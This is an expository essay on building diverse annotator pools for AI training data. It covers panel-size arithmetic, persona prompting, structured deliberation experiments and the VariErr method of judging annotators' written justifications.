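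A difference between demographic groups that is small on average can be large on a few items. Suppose men and women label 95% of posts alike, but women are 40 percentage points more likely to call the remaining 5% toxic. The gap over the whole dataset is only two points, yet a team without women would label those posts very differently. Maurer and colleagues therefore suggest matching annotators to items, for instance by having many women of different backgrounds label posts that contain slurs aimed at women. Different backgrounds matter because members of a group rarely all agree. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within demographic groups, which is also a problem for models that assign one label per group.

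### Finding people with the relevant knowledge

Before recruiting, a team should work out what its annotators need to know. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend task analysis, a family of methods for identifying the knowledge a job requires and building a team whose members complement one another. A team labelling abusive posts could take 50 examples from its pilot and write beside each what a reader must know to understand it, such as current slang, the history of a slur or the customs of a gaming forum. This list is a better guide to recruitment than a table of census categories.

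The team can then screen for experience, for example by asking whether applicants have received this kind of abuse, moderated a forum where it was common or worked with people it targets. The questions should describe specific incidents, because people differ in what they call abuse. Díaz and colleagues cite evidence that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. Screening applicants by how often they agree with the researchers, as OpenAI partly did for InstructGPT, works against this purpose because it can exclude people who know something the researchers don't.

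Fazelpour and Fleisher advise partnering with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups to draw on knowledge that people build up collectively. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, shows part of what this involves. The researchers set out to write rules for chatbots with members of four groups in the United States: women, and Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. Experts on abuse aimed at these groups, from backgrounds such as journalism and civil rights law, first listed common themes in that abuse. The researchers used the list to generate conversations with a chatbot, then picked ambiguous ones, leaving out the plainly harmless and the extreme.

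In eight online meetings, 44 participants then discussed whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate. They rated the replies and gave reasons before the discussion, and rated them again afterwards. In each community's first meeting, participants also said what the experts' themes had missed, and the researchers added their answers to the material for the second meeting. The researchers wrote 38 rules from the participants' comments, and four experts checked that the wording was faithful to those comments.

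The rules differed from those that AI developers had written. About 21% of the researchers' classifications of STELA's rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% for DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot and none for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. Participants also wanted chatbots to give sources and avoid guessing who the user was.

STELA follows only part of the framework's advice. An outside vendor recruited the participants by demographic group, and they did not have to show experience of working on the issues. The experts came closer to having standpoints in Fazelpour and Fleisher's sense, but they prepared and checked the material and did not join the discussions. The study also had no comparison group from outside the four communities. The rules might therefore differ from the developers' because of who took part, or because anyone discussing ambiguous examples of prejudice would ask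 for impartiality.

### How many people a panel needs

Even when a pool includes annotators who hold a relevant view, random assignment can leave them out of the group that labels a given item. Suppose 20% of the pool holds the view and each item goes to five annotators at random. The chance that none of the five holds it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance that one or two do is 61%, and the others can then outvote them. The chance that at least three do, enough for a majority, is 6%.

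One dissenting label looks much like a slip, so a team may want at least two people with the relevant knowledge on every item. Enlarging random panels is an expensive way to get them. If a share *p* of the pool has the knowledge, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes fewer than two of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For *p* = 0.2, this first falls below 5% when *n* is 22. A team that reserves two places for people with the knowledge needs only two annotators per item.

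| Share of the pool with the knowledge | Chance that a random five includes nobody with it | Chance that they are a majority of the five | Random panel needed for a 95% chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 0.1% | 93 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.9% | 46 |
| 20% | 33% | 6% | 22 |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 8 |

Reserved places save this much only if the team fills them based on what people know. If it fills two places by demographic group, and half of the group's members have the knowledge, there is a one in four chance that neither recruit has it. As the last row shows, the team would need eight members of the group instead of two to be 95% sure of getting two with the knowledge. Assuming that two are enough is the false confidence that Fazelpour and Fleisher describe.

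Two reserved annotators on a panel of five can still be outvoted, so the project team must either keep their labels separate or change the voting rule. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule that accepts a label if any one member of a small team applies it. The task was to identify political posts in material from a Russian disinformation campaign. Politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of a correct answer compared with like-minded teams, although a person's own affiliation did not predict accuracy. This is consistent with people of different politics making different mistakes.

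However, the study's other figures make this hard to rely on. If one "yes" is enough, a team should catch at least as many political posts as its members do alone. But the reported share fell from nearly 70% for individuals to about 40% for teams. The researchers also left the make-up of the teams to chance.

Even with careful recruitment, a group can be underrepresented in the labels if its members label fewer items than other annotators. If the 20% who hold the relevant view each label half as many items as everyone else, they supply only 11% of the labels, and the chance that an item's five labels include none of theirs rises from 33% to about 55%. A cap on labels per person prevents this. But a very low cap makes it hard to tell whether an annotator is consistent, and Maurer and colleagues analysed only people who had labelled at least ten items. For a small dataset, the simplest solution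 is to have everyone rate every item, as in PluriHarms.

### Language models as substitutes

Recruiting people with rare knowledge takes time and money, so some teams use persona prompting, in which a language model is asked to answer as a member of the missing group would. A related method is to ask the model to estimate what share of the group would give each answer.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a statistical case for such estimates. At least 50 members of a given group had judged whether each of 120 online comments was toxic. Without seeing these judgments, models estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Models also did better than people guessing their own group's opinion.

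A few labels give only a very rough estimate of a group's opinion, which helps explain the result. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, a single woman's yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average of five answers has a fifth of that variance, so its typical error is about 20 percentage points, compared with about 26 for three answers. A model can therefore match a small panel and still be far from the group's actual opinion. Adding more people keeps reducing the error, but asking the same model again helps little because its answers barely change.

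An average can also hide the disagreement entirely. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) describes a comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. The two groups had the same average, but the men all chose points near the middle of the scale, while two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. When the researchers told a version of Meta's Llama to judge as a woman, it assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all".

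Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models in this way on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Without a persona, the models came closest to the ratings of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a persona made little difference on average to models trained to follow instructions, but it brought their predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so stronger current models may do better. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that personas often failed to improve labels of sexism and sometimes made them worse.

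The two lines of research are compatible. Amin and colleagues asked for a group's average, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions of ratings. Neither tested whether a model can supply a standpoint. Only some members of a group may have that standpoint, and an average would dilute it. Amin and colleagues want people to do the work when a group is rare or very specific, or when taking part matters in itself. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang and Morgenstern (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. They also urge caution when participants' identities are relevant to the task.

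A team can use models to supplement its annotators. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes collecting some human labels to correct the models' errors, with more from the groups whose labels the models predict least accurately.

### Checking what people know, and what it costs them

A team that recruits annotators for their standpoints needs a way to verify that applicants have them. If it accepts only people whose labels match its own idea of what is harmful, it selects for agreement and learns nothing about their knowledge. Under the achievement thesis, people acquire a standpoint through collective work, which a team can check without relying on labels. Before labelling starts, it can ask applicants what collective work they have done and with whom, and confirm the answers with the organisation. It can also test applicants on facts with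 documented answers, such as what a coded term refers to, and include a few invented terms to catch guessing.

These checks can't establish that someone is right about a disputed post. Activist organisations attract people with particular politics, although recruiting through several organisations reduces this problem. Knowing what a slur means also doesn't settle whether a particular joke is harmful, so a standpoint is best treated as a reason to look closely at someone's dissent before discarding it.

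Reserved places can also become tokenism when a project invites one person to speak for a whole group and then outvotes them. It helps to have at least two annotators from the group and to keep their labels. STELA went further by letting participants add themes to the material, which gave them some influence over the questions as well as the answers.

Information about annotators can identify them. The dataset that Mohammadi and colleagues used had 725 annotators with 266 different combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and country, an average of fewer than three people per combination. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could often narrow down which labels were the colleague's. Grouping the 45 countries into five regions cut the number of combinations to 117. Screening for experience adds another risk, because a record that someone has suffered abuse is more sensitive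 than a record of their age. A team can store only that the person met the criterion.

Reserving places for annotators with relevant knowledge also gives them more work each. If 20 of 100 annotators have that knowledge, and two of the five places on each of 1,000 items are reserved for them, those 20 must provide 100 labels each, while the other 80 provide about 38. If the items are abusive, the people targeted by such abuse read the most of it. Pay on crowdwork platforms rarely reflects this. Díaz and colleagues cite a median of roughly $2 an hour on Mechanical Turk, whereas STELA paid $75.

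Annotators with the relevant knowledge have less work if places are reserved for them only on the items that need it. If a quarter of the items need it and the rest go to random panels, the 20 people with that knowledge provide about 63 labels each and the others about 47. People who don't know a slur will miss the posts that contain it, so the annotators with the knowledge should help to choose the items and should see a random sample of the ones left out.

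## Letting annotators work alone or together

Annotators who know different things can help a project without meeting, because their mistakes partly cancel out in a vote. They can also help by talking, which spreads one person's knowledge to the rest. The choice between voting and talking belongs to the process stage of the framework, and Fazelpour and Fleisher favor talking. They write that the benefits of diversity do not come from adding up isolated judgments. That is too strong, given how much accuracy a vote of independent annotators can gain. But an answer that only one person knows will be outvoted, like the small cancer that two of the three specialists in the biopsy study missed until they met.

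### What people gain by arguing

Some of the benefit of a socially mixed group comes before discussion starts. According to research that Fazelpour and Fleisher cite, people in these groups expect the others to know different things, so they prepare better and share information more thoroughly. People in uniform groups overestimate how much everyone already knows and leave important facts unsaid.

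Annotators who disagree owe each other reasons. If one calls a post toxic because of a coded term and another objects, the first has to explain what the term refers to, and both then have that evidence. Disagreement also divides the work of finding evidence, because each side looks for support for its own answer and faults in the other's. Favouring one's own view is a weakness in someone who works alone, but in a group it means that someone looks for evidence for each answer and that a minority view survives long enough to be examined. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite evidence that groups whose members disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

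These benefits require annotators who actually disagree about the item. Mixing backgrounds makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The benefits also take time, and a crowdworker with two minutes per post can give a reason but can hardly look for evidence.

### What they can lose

People also agree for bad reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher acknowledge that group members may hide their doubts to show that they belong or to avoid disapproval, even when the group only appears to agree. They expect this pressure to be weaker in diverse groups. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) notes that research has given mixed results on whether social influence helps or harms a crowd's combined judgment.

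A simple model shows how conformity harms annotation. Suppose five annotators would each be right 80% of the time when judging alone. One posts a label where the other four can see it, and each of the four copies it half the time and otherwise judges independently.

| | All five judge independently | Four copy the first label half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94% | 83% |
| All five agree | 33% | 55% |
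| Share of unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 4.7% |

Copying makes the labels worse while making them look better. A team that watched only Krippendorff's alpha would conclude that the discussion had worked.

Honest persuasion can also do harm, because it can move people away from right answers. If a share *a* of annotators are right beforehand, and discussion corrects a wrong answer with probability *g* and spoils a right one with probability *b*, the share who are right afterwards is *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*g*. Accuracy improves only if *g*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If 95% are right beforehand, discussion must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This threshold falls to 4 times if 80% are right, and to about 1.4 times if 58% are. Discussion is therefore most likely to help on hard items, and requiring it on easy ones risks lowering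 accuracy.

### Experiments on argument and accuracy

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested argument on questions that crowdworkers often get wrong. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a named person had lived in a named place. The official guidelines make this harder than it sounds. For example, a person who holds national office counts as having lived in the country, but working in a city doesn't automatically count as having lived there.

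In one experiment, 116 people worked without meeting each other. Each answered a question, gave a reason, then read an argument that an earlier worker had written for the opposite answer and decided whether to switch. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for 51 people who only answered. The counter-arguments account for less than half of this gain, since the first group had already reached 66% before reading any. Writing a reason may explain the rest, although the researchers couldn't rule out a difference in who took part. The researchers also chose the counter-arguments from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, which a project can do only if it knows some of the correct answers.

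Persuasive arguments were not reliably correct. In an early prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon right answers as good arguments persuaded to abandon wrong ones. Arguments that Drapeau and colleagues later wrote themselves changed workers' minds 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but about the same share of changes led to the right answer in both cases.

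The complete workflow reached 84% on 20 very hard sentences. On the same budget, a majority vote of people working alone reached 58%, and an algorithm that weighted them by estimated reliability reached 64%. Adding more people working alone made no difference after the first three or four, because most people made the same mistake on the questions that the vote got wrong, and independence helps least when mistakes are shared.

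However, the 84% depends on a filter that Drapeau and colleagues used to keep only workers whose written reasons scored as complex on a readability formula. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tried the same filter in pilots for *Cicero* and found that it had little effect. The filter could also exclude knowledgeable people who write simply, such as those working in a second language.

Chen and colleagues replaced the single counter-argument with a live chat between two workers who had given opposite answers. On 23 questions of the same kind, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among workers who chatted and by 6.8 among those who read one counter-argument. The groups were small: the chats had batches of 9, 16 and 13 workers, and the comparison had 12. In a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

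The workers' training and the length of the chats matter to anyone who wants to copy this experiment. Workers had to answer every test question on the rules correctly before they could start, and the training taught them to recognise a good argument. Each chat took 225 seconds, compared with 14 for reading a counter-argument. The average worker spent about 29 minutes on 7.7 chats or about 4 minutes reading 16.8 counter-arguments. Reading counter-arguments gained roughly three times as much accuracy per minute. Live chat is worth the extra time mainly on items that a written counter-argument has failed to settle.

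### Pairing people with different views

The framework's case for diversity depends on how different the partners are, which neither experiment varied. *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2020) varied this in two randomized experiments. Fazelpour and Fleisher list this work among efforts in promising directions, but its results give their prediction little support.

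In the first experiment, workers learned to tell apart two styles of computer-generated faces, which differed in skin and hair colour. Some workers learned from examples to notice skin, and others to notice hair. Of the 392 people who provided valid data, 116 then worked alone and the rest formed 138 pairs. In 78 pairs the partners had the same training, and in 60 they had different training. Partners answered separately, saw each other's answers, chatted for up to two minutes and then gave final answers separately.

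Pairs whose partners had different training were slightly more accurate than people working alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). They were no more accurate than pairs whose partners had the same training (*p* = 0.956). This held even on tasks where the faces differed clearly in only one feature, which one partner in a mixed pair had learned to notice and the other was likely to miss.

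The second experiment used views that people already held. Liberal and conservative workers judged whether political statements were factual claims or opinions. People tend to call such statements factual when they agree with them. The experiment compared 101 people working alone, 68 politically matched pairs and 47 mixed pairs. Duan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups (*p* = 0.193).

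Samples of this size could miss a modest benefit from mixing, so a result like this doesn't prove that mixing makes no difference. The conditions also made a benefit unlikely. Partners exchanged about three messages per task, and the chat logs from the face experiment show that some didn't understand what the other was describing. Nobody told the workers that their partner might see things differently, so they had no reason to prepare for disagreement, and the framework's argument about preparation remains untested here.

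But most annotation consists of two-minute tasks done by strangers, and there is no good evidence that pairing opposites under those conditions works better than pairing any two people. Duan and colleagues conclude that people with different perspectives need help to understand each other. A project could tell each partner what the other has experience of, ask them to restate the other's reason before giving a final label, and have them spend longer on fewer items.

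### Which disputes discussion settles

Unlike the studies described so far, *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) included a task with no official answer. Its 316 crowdworkers judged either whether a sentence linked a person to a place or whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. They first labelled alone, highlighted their evidence and stated their confidence. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter, who discussed the item under pseudonyms in two rounds of text chat. After the discussion, each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".

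The 308 groups that remained after dropouts were less likely to agree when members attributed the dispute to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the researchers' model, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when every member blamed taste as when nobody did, and about a quarter as high for each of the other two causes. But members named these causes after the discussion, and some may have called the question subjective because they had failed to agree. The figures therefore don't show that a team could predict which disputes discussion would resolve.

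Surprisingly, the odds of agreeing were about half as high for groups that began with a 2–1 split as for groups that began with a 1–1 split. Groups whose members wrote similar amounts were also less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. One possible explanation is that a dispute ends quickly when one person has a decisive point, but goes on when the arguments are evenly matched.

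Agreement was more often correct when members traced the dispute to missing context, and less often when they thought resolving it required an expert. Discussion can stop people from filling a gap with assumptions, but it can't supply knowledge nobody in the group has. This supports handling items differently depending on the problem. For example, the 2023 workflow *Judgment Sieve* gives ambiguous items more context and sends disputed ones to deliberation.

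On the sentences with official answers, people were significantly more accurate after discussion. Two comparison groups reconsidered their answers without discussion. One group, of 26 people, learned how others had voted, and the other, of 24, did not. Neither improved detectably. The gain seems to come from exchanging reasons, since knowing that others disagreed was not enough.

Schaekermann and colleagues also conclude that their design discouraged groupthink, because 2–1 groups settled on the majority's answer no more often than they did anything else (*p* = 0.44). That test is weak because it counts unresolved cases together with cases where the minority's answer prevailed, and it doesn't separate dissenters who were persuaded from those who gave in. The researchers also promised a bonus of $0.50 when every member of a group chose the correct answer, which rewards unanimity as well as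 accuracy. A project that wants honest dissent should pay people for taking part in the discussion, whatever its result.

### A language model as the discussion partner

Live discussion is hard to organise. Schaekermann's workers did about an hour of work across four sessions that started an hour apart, and more than a fifth of them didn't finish. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the other people with a chatbot that could start whenever an annotator was ready. They told the model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, to question annotators' reasoning without arguing for an answer or bringing in outside knowledge. Each of the 133 annotators labelled one review and one sentence from Schaekermann's datasets, discussed both with the chatbot and labelled them again.

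On the sentences with official answers, accuracy rose from 54% to 65%, but the sample is small: 46 labels out of 71 were correct instead of 38. Khadar and colleagues compare this with a rise from 47.2% to 48.9% in Schaekermann's data. That isn't a fair comparison of chatbots and people, because the older data come from different workers and include items that nobody discussed. Khadar and colleagues also had no group that simply took a second look.

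The chatbot sometimes misdescribed the task, saying that a sentence had to state the relation outright when implying it was enough. It also told one person which label was more accurate. Both errors pushed people towards "not expressed", which was the right answer for most of the labels. Even so, the changes were selective, since nine fewer people wrongly said that the relation was there and only one more wrongly said that it wasn't.

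The effect on confidence is more worrying. Across both tasks, the share of labels that people were "very sure" of rose from 58% to 85%. The researchers treat this as a benefit, and for the sarcasm task it may mean that people had clarified their views. But on the task with official answers, a third of the final labels were still wrong. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the annotator's label, and some participants complained that it was an echo chamber. If everyone ends up certain, a project can no longer use stated confidence to find doubtful labels.

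A chatbot could also weaken the views a project most wants to keep. Khadar and colleagues warn that a model may push back against legitimate but unusual opinions because its training data contain few of them. If only dissenters have to talk to it, they also earn less per hour. Khadar and colleagues suggest giving every annotator the same chance of a conversation, or paying for the extra time. Even neutral questions can change what people think. *Beyond argumentation* reports experiments on contested US policies with 5,000 participants, in which Socratic dialogue with an AI moderated extreme positions on one form of gun regulation more than reflective writing did. Such moderation may be good for public debate, but it would distort a dataset meant to record how far opinions differ.

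A more common use of AI is to show annotators a suggested label to accept or correct. As Munir and colleagues observed, people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, so it can work like the first label in the model of copying above. It can do more harm than a colleague who speaks first, because the colleague influences only one panel, while the same AI model makes suggestions to every panel and its errors can spread through the whole dataset. If the model fails to detect a coded slur, all five annotators may start from "not toxic" on every post that contains it.

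Teams can reduce this risk by hiding the suggestion until the annotator has given a first label, though this saves less time than showing it from the start. They can also measure the risk by withholding suggestions on a random tenth of the items. If annotators split on 26% of those items but on 12% of the rest, the suggestions are removing disagreement. Teams can then use items with known answers to help tell whether the suggestions are mainly preventing slips or spreading the model's mistakes.

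### Designs between isolation and open discussion

In every experiment described here, people chose a label before they saw anyone else's view. The first labels are therefore independent and can still go to a vote, and comparing them with the final labels shows who changed their mind. Answering first may also help people think, since accuracy didn't improve when Drapeau and colleagues showed workers arguments for both sides before they had answered. A project that adopts this design should store the first and final labels separately.

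Otherwise, the discussion may only serve to produce a single answer. For *Sarc7* (2025), four annotators independently sorted 690 sarcastic lines of dialogue into seven types. If three agreed, they kept that label. If not, the annotators discussed the line and settled it by majority vote. The rule saves time, but a lone dissenter never gets to explain, and that person may be the only one who understood the remark. If the other three were sent the dissenter's reason, as in MicroTalk, each would need about 15 seconds to read and consider it.

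Anonymity removes some of the pressure to conform. Schaekermann and colleagues used pseudonyms, and chose text over speech because tone of voice can sway a group. The Delphi method, an older procedure for consulting experts, avoids direct contact between them. Experts give estimates and reasons in rounds, and a facilitator summarises them and leaves out what seems irrelevant. But a facilitator who doesn't know the slur may discard the one reason that matters. Annotators can share relevant experience without giving their names, for instance by writing that they have moderated a forum where the term was common.

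Teams can also limit who talks to whom. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest networks that expose people to disagreement where it is most useful, without the effort of connecting everyone, but they don't recommend a particular network for annotation. A simple option is to split 15 annotators into five groups of three, which cuts the number of pairs who talk to each other from 105 to 15. If all five groups separately reach the same answer, that is much stronger evidence than 15 people agreeing in one open discussion, because an early speaker can mislead only one group. If each group agrees internally but the groups reach different answers, the result depends on who was in each group, and the team should treat the item as unsettled.

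A small group may have no member with the relevant knowledge. If 20% of the pool has it, a random group of three has a 51% chance of including nobody who does. The team can reserve a place in each group for someone with this knowledge, or let the groups exchange one written reason each before their members give final labels.

### Choosing a design

The experiments mostly measured how accurately people applied a rule or solved a puzzle. They support letting annotators discuss hard items when the goal is accuracy and the annotators have learned the rules. They give no reason for discussion when the goal is to record what people believe, because the answer to record is then each person's first, private one.

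| Situation | What annotators should do | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| The labels record people's own beliefs | Work alone | The private labels |
| Any attentive person can answer | Work alone, then vote | Every vote |
| People are guessing at missing information | Get the information, then label again alone | Both labels and the added context |
| The question has a right answer, and people know different things | Label alone, then read the opposing reasons; discuss live only if the split remains and matters | First labels, final labels and messages |
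| The rule itself is vague | Stop discussing and have the team rewrite the rule | The old labels and the version of the rule |

A team that can't tell which situation it is in should have annotators label alone first, because it can add a discussion later but can't recover independent judgments once annotators have talked.

After a discussion, the team needs to know whether annotators learned something or merely gave in. It can't tell this from how often the majority wins, because in a group split 2–1, the majority needs only one person to switch, while the minority needs two. If each member independently has a one in four chance of switching, regardless of the arguments, the majority wins three times as often as the minority.

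Control items allow a better test, because the team can compare how often lone dissenters give way when they are wrong and when they are right. If they yield 60% of the time when wrong and 20% when right, they are responding to the reasons given. If the figures are 60% and 55%, they are deferring to the majority. Rising agreement without rising accuracy on these items also suggests deference.

Other signs don't require known answers. The team can choose at random who posts first and check whether the final labels follow that person's. It can ask everyone who switches to name the fact or rule that changed their mind, and look for replies that mention only what the others thought. It should also check whether the same people always give way, particularly annotators recruited for their subject knowledge.

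As a final check, the team can ask some participants to label the same items again, alone, a few weeks later. People who were persuaded should mostly keep their new answer, while those who gave in may return to their old one. The team also needs a comparison group that never discussed the items, because people are inconsistent even without discussion. For example, the participants who repeated their comparisons of chatbot replies after three days did not always make the same choice.

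## Asking for reasons as well as labels

Annotators can also share their reasons without meeting, by writing down why they chose each label. Research papers call these written reasons explanations or rationales. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend collecting them because this keeps some of the benefits of disagreement in projects that cannot include discussion. They give no experimental evidence for this, but a few datasets now contain enough written reasons to test parts of their argument.

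### What a justification adds

Most of these datasets use natural language inference (NLI). An annotator reads a short text called the premise, assumes it is true, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true ("entailment"), is false ("contradiction") or could be either ("neutral").

An annotator's reason can show that a label was a mistake. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) includes an item whose premise is about people who made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity. One annotator chose entailment because both sentences suggested "that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence is about that, so the annotator was probably thinking of another item, but without the reason the label would have looked like a minority reading.

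An annotator's explanation can also pass on knowledge. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) describes LiveNLI, a dataset in which 48 native English speakers explained their labels for 122 items. One premise mentioned wax models on display in a museum, and the hypothesis was that thousands of people came to see them. All five annotators in an earlier project had chosen neutral. One of the new annotators argued that the hypothesis was probably true because a museum could hardly stay open for long without thousands of visitors, a claim that other people can check or dispute.

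Justifications also show whether annotators agree for one reason or several. Suppose five annotators, each right 80% of the time, all label a text "toxic". The odds that the label is correct can range from 4 to 1, if they all rely on the same reason, to 1,024 to 1, if they judge independently. If some point to one word and the rest to a threat in the last line, and the two readings are independent, the odds are 16 to 1. A team that has only the labels can't tell which figure applies.

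### The VariErr procedure

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built their dataset, VariErr, to separate annotation errors from labels that have a valid reason. They worked in four steps:

1. Four annotators, three of them master's students in computational linguistics and the fourth the paper's first author, separately labelled the same 500 NLI items. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence justification for each. This produced 1,933 justifications.
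2. Each annotator then took a break of at least a month.
3. All four judged every justification, including their own, without seeing who had written it. They answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether it made sense for its label. Four judgments on each of 1,933 justifications make 7,732.
4. The researchers counted a label as an error on an item if none of the annotators who had chosen it upheld their own justification.

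They also calculated what would remain if peers decided, with a justification surviving when at least two of the other three annotators accepted it.

| | Before judging | Upheld by their authors | Upheld by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Earlier annotators had disagreed about all of these items, so an ordinary dataset would start with fewer labels per item. But many items keep more than one label whichever rule the team applies, and this is the variation worth preserving.

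The rise in alpha is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because deleting labels that colleagues reject is almost bound to raise agreement, much as keeping only the most similar scores did in HelpSteer2. The rise to 0.50 is stronger evidence, because annotators ruled only on their own labels. But they could see the other justifications, and some may have deferred to what looked like the majority. A comparison group of annotators who reread only their own justifications would show how much of the change came from deference.

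### Who decides what counts as an error

One VariErr item shows how much the rule matters. In its premise, newspaper preprints might sell for as little as 5 or 6 cents each. Its hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Label and justification, in short | Its author | The other three |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment: a piece costs 5 dollars | Rejects it | All reject it |
| Neutral: the premise gives only a lowest price | Accepts it | All accept it |
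| Neutral: the premise gives no maximum | Accepts it | All accept it |
| Contradiction: the premise has 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejects it | Two accept it, one rejects it |

The rule that Weber-Genzel and colleagues adopted makes contradiction an error here and neutral the only valid label. If peers decided instead, both labels would be valid. On a strict reading, the author was right to withdraw contradiction, because the lowest price doesn't tell us the highest. But someone could reasonably infer that something that sells for a few cents never costs $5. The question also made it easy for peers to accept a label. One had chosen neutral and still agreed that the case for contradiction made sense.

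Annotators did not uphold 61 of their own justifications for neutral, but their peers upheld 35 of those. Across the whole dataset, 129 of the 878 labels are errors if judged by the annotators who assigned them, and 236 if judged by their peers.

Letting annotators decide whether their own labels stand helps a project that wants to keep minority knowledge. If one annotator in four recognises a slur, three colleagues who have never heard of it can't delete the label. Peers may also judge unfairly. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), an earlier paper on LiveNLI, cites evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with. However, this rule also lets a confident annotator keep a plain mistake in the dataset. A team that stores all four judgments of each justification doesn't have to choose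 a rule in advance, because users of the dataset can apply whichever one suits them.

### What it costs, and when less will do

Each of VariErr's four annotators spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining and about 15 hours judging. That makes 164 hours in total, or nearly 20 person-minutes per item, with 12.5 spent on labelling and explaining and 7 on judging. At $15 an hour, an item costs about $5. At the same pace, a dataset of 20,000 posts, about the size of HateXplain, would take some 6,600 hours.

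It makes sense to ask annotators for their reasons on a small set of items that many people will rely on, such as a test set for comparing models. When any attentive person can answer the questions, a team can ask for reasons in the pilot, use them to fix the instructions, and then stop asking.

Many projects fall in between and can ask for reasons only on disputed items. Suppose four annotators label 1,000 items, and each takes half a minute per item when they don't have to give reasons. Labelling takes about 33 hours, while the full VariErr procedure would take about 330. If the annotators disagree on 250 items, and the team runs the full procedure on those and on 50 unanimous ones chosen at random, the total is about 130 hours. The unanimous sample is worth including because LiveNLI had 12 items on which all five earlier annotators had agreed, and the new annotators disagreed on these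 too, with legitimate reasons.

When a team goes back to disputed items, annotators may no longer remember why they chose their labels. The team should therefore show each item again without the old label and ask for a label and a reason together. If the label changes, the first one was probably a slip or a close decision.

A team can also reduce or skip the second round. Jiang and colleagues had none, but by reading the justifications they found six responses, on three items, from people who had misread the sentences. This takes little work, though researchers have to decide what counts as a misreading. A language model can do some of the judging. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, rate how much sense each justification made. Of the 100 labels it rated lowest, 46 were errors by the study's rule. The 100 labels whose justifications peers had accepted the fewest times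 included 47 errors, and the 100 labels that the fewest annotators had chosen included 42. Justifications therefore add little if a team only wants a list of suspicious labels, but the team needs them to find out which of those labels are defensible.

### Agreement and disagreement beneath the labels

Annotators who choose the same label may have understood the item differently. In one LiveNLI item, the speaker in the premise was sick of winter because everything looked so dead, and the hypothesis was "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker had complained about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. The first reason assumes that both sentences are about the same season and the second doesn't, so a change in the guidelines could invalidate only one of them. Jiang and colleagues found such differences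 among annotators who chose the same label in about 13% of items.

*LiTEx* (2025) reports a much higher figure. It divides justifications for NLI labels into eight kinds, six based on the text, such as the meaning of a word or the absence of some information, and two based on world knowledge. Of 1,002 items with at least three justifications for the same label, 61.2% had more than one kind. The two figures measure different things. Jiang and colleagues counted only very different justifications, while the *LiTEx* items come from e-SNLI, whose annotators had to explain a label that earlier workers had already settled on. The 61.2% therefore shows how often people justify a given label in different ways, not how often they choose it for different reasons.

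Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, offer a better estimate because they applied the same eight kinds of reason to LiveNLI and VariErr, where people explained their own choices. They compared four annotators from each dataset. On items where all four chose the same label, two annotators gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. Some of the other pairs will have differed only because the researchers' coder sorted their justifications inconsistently.

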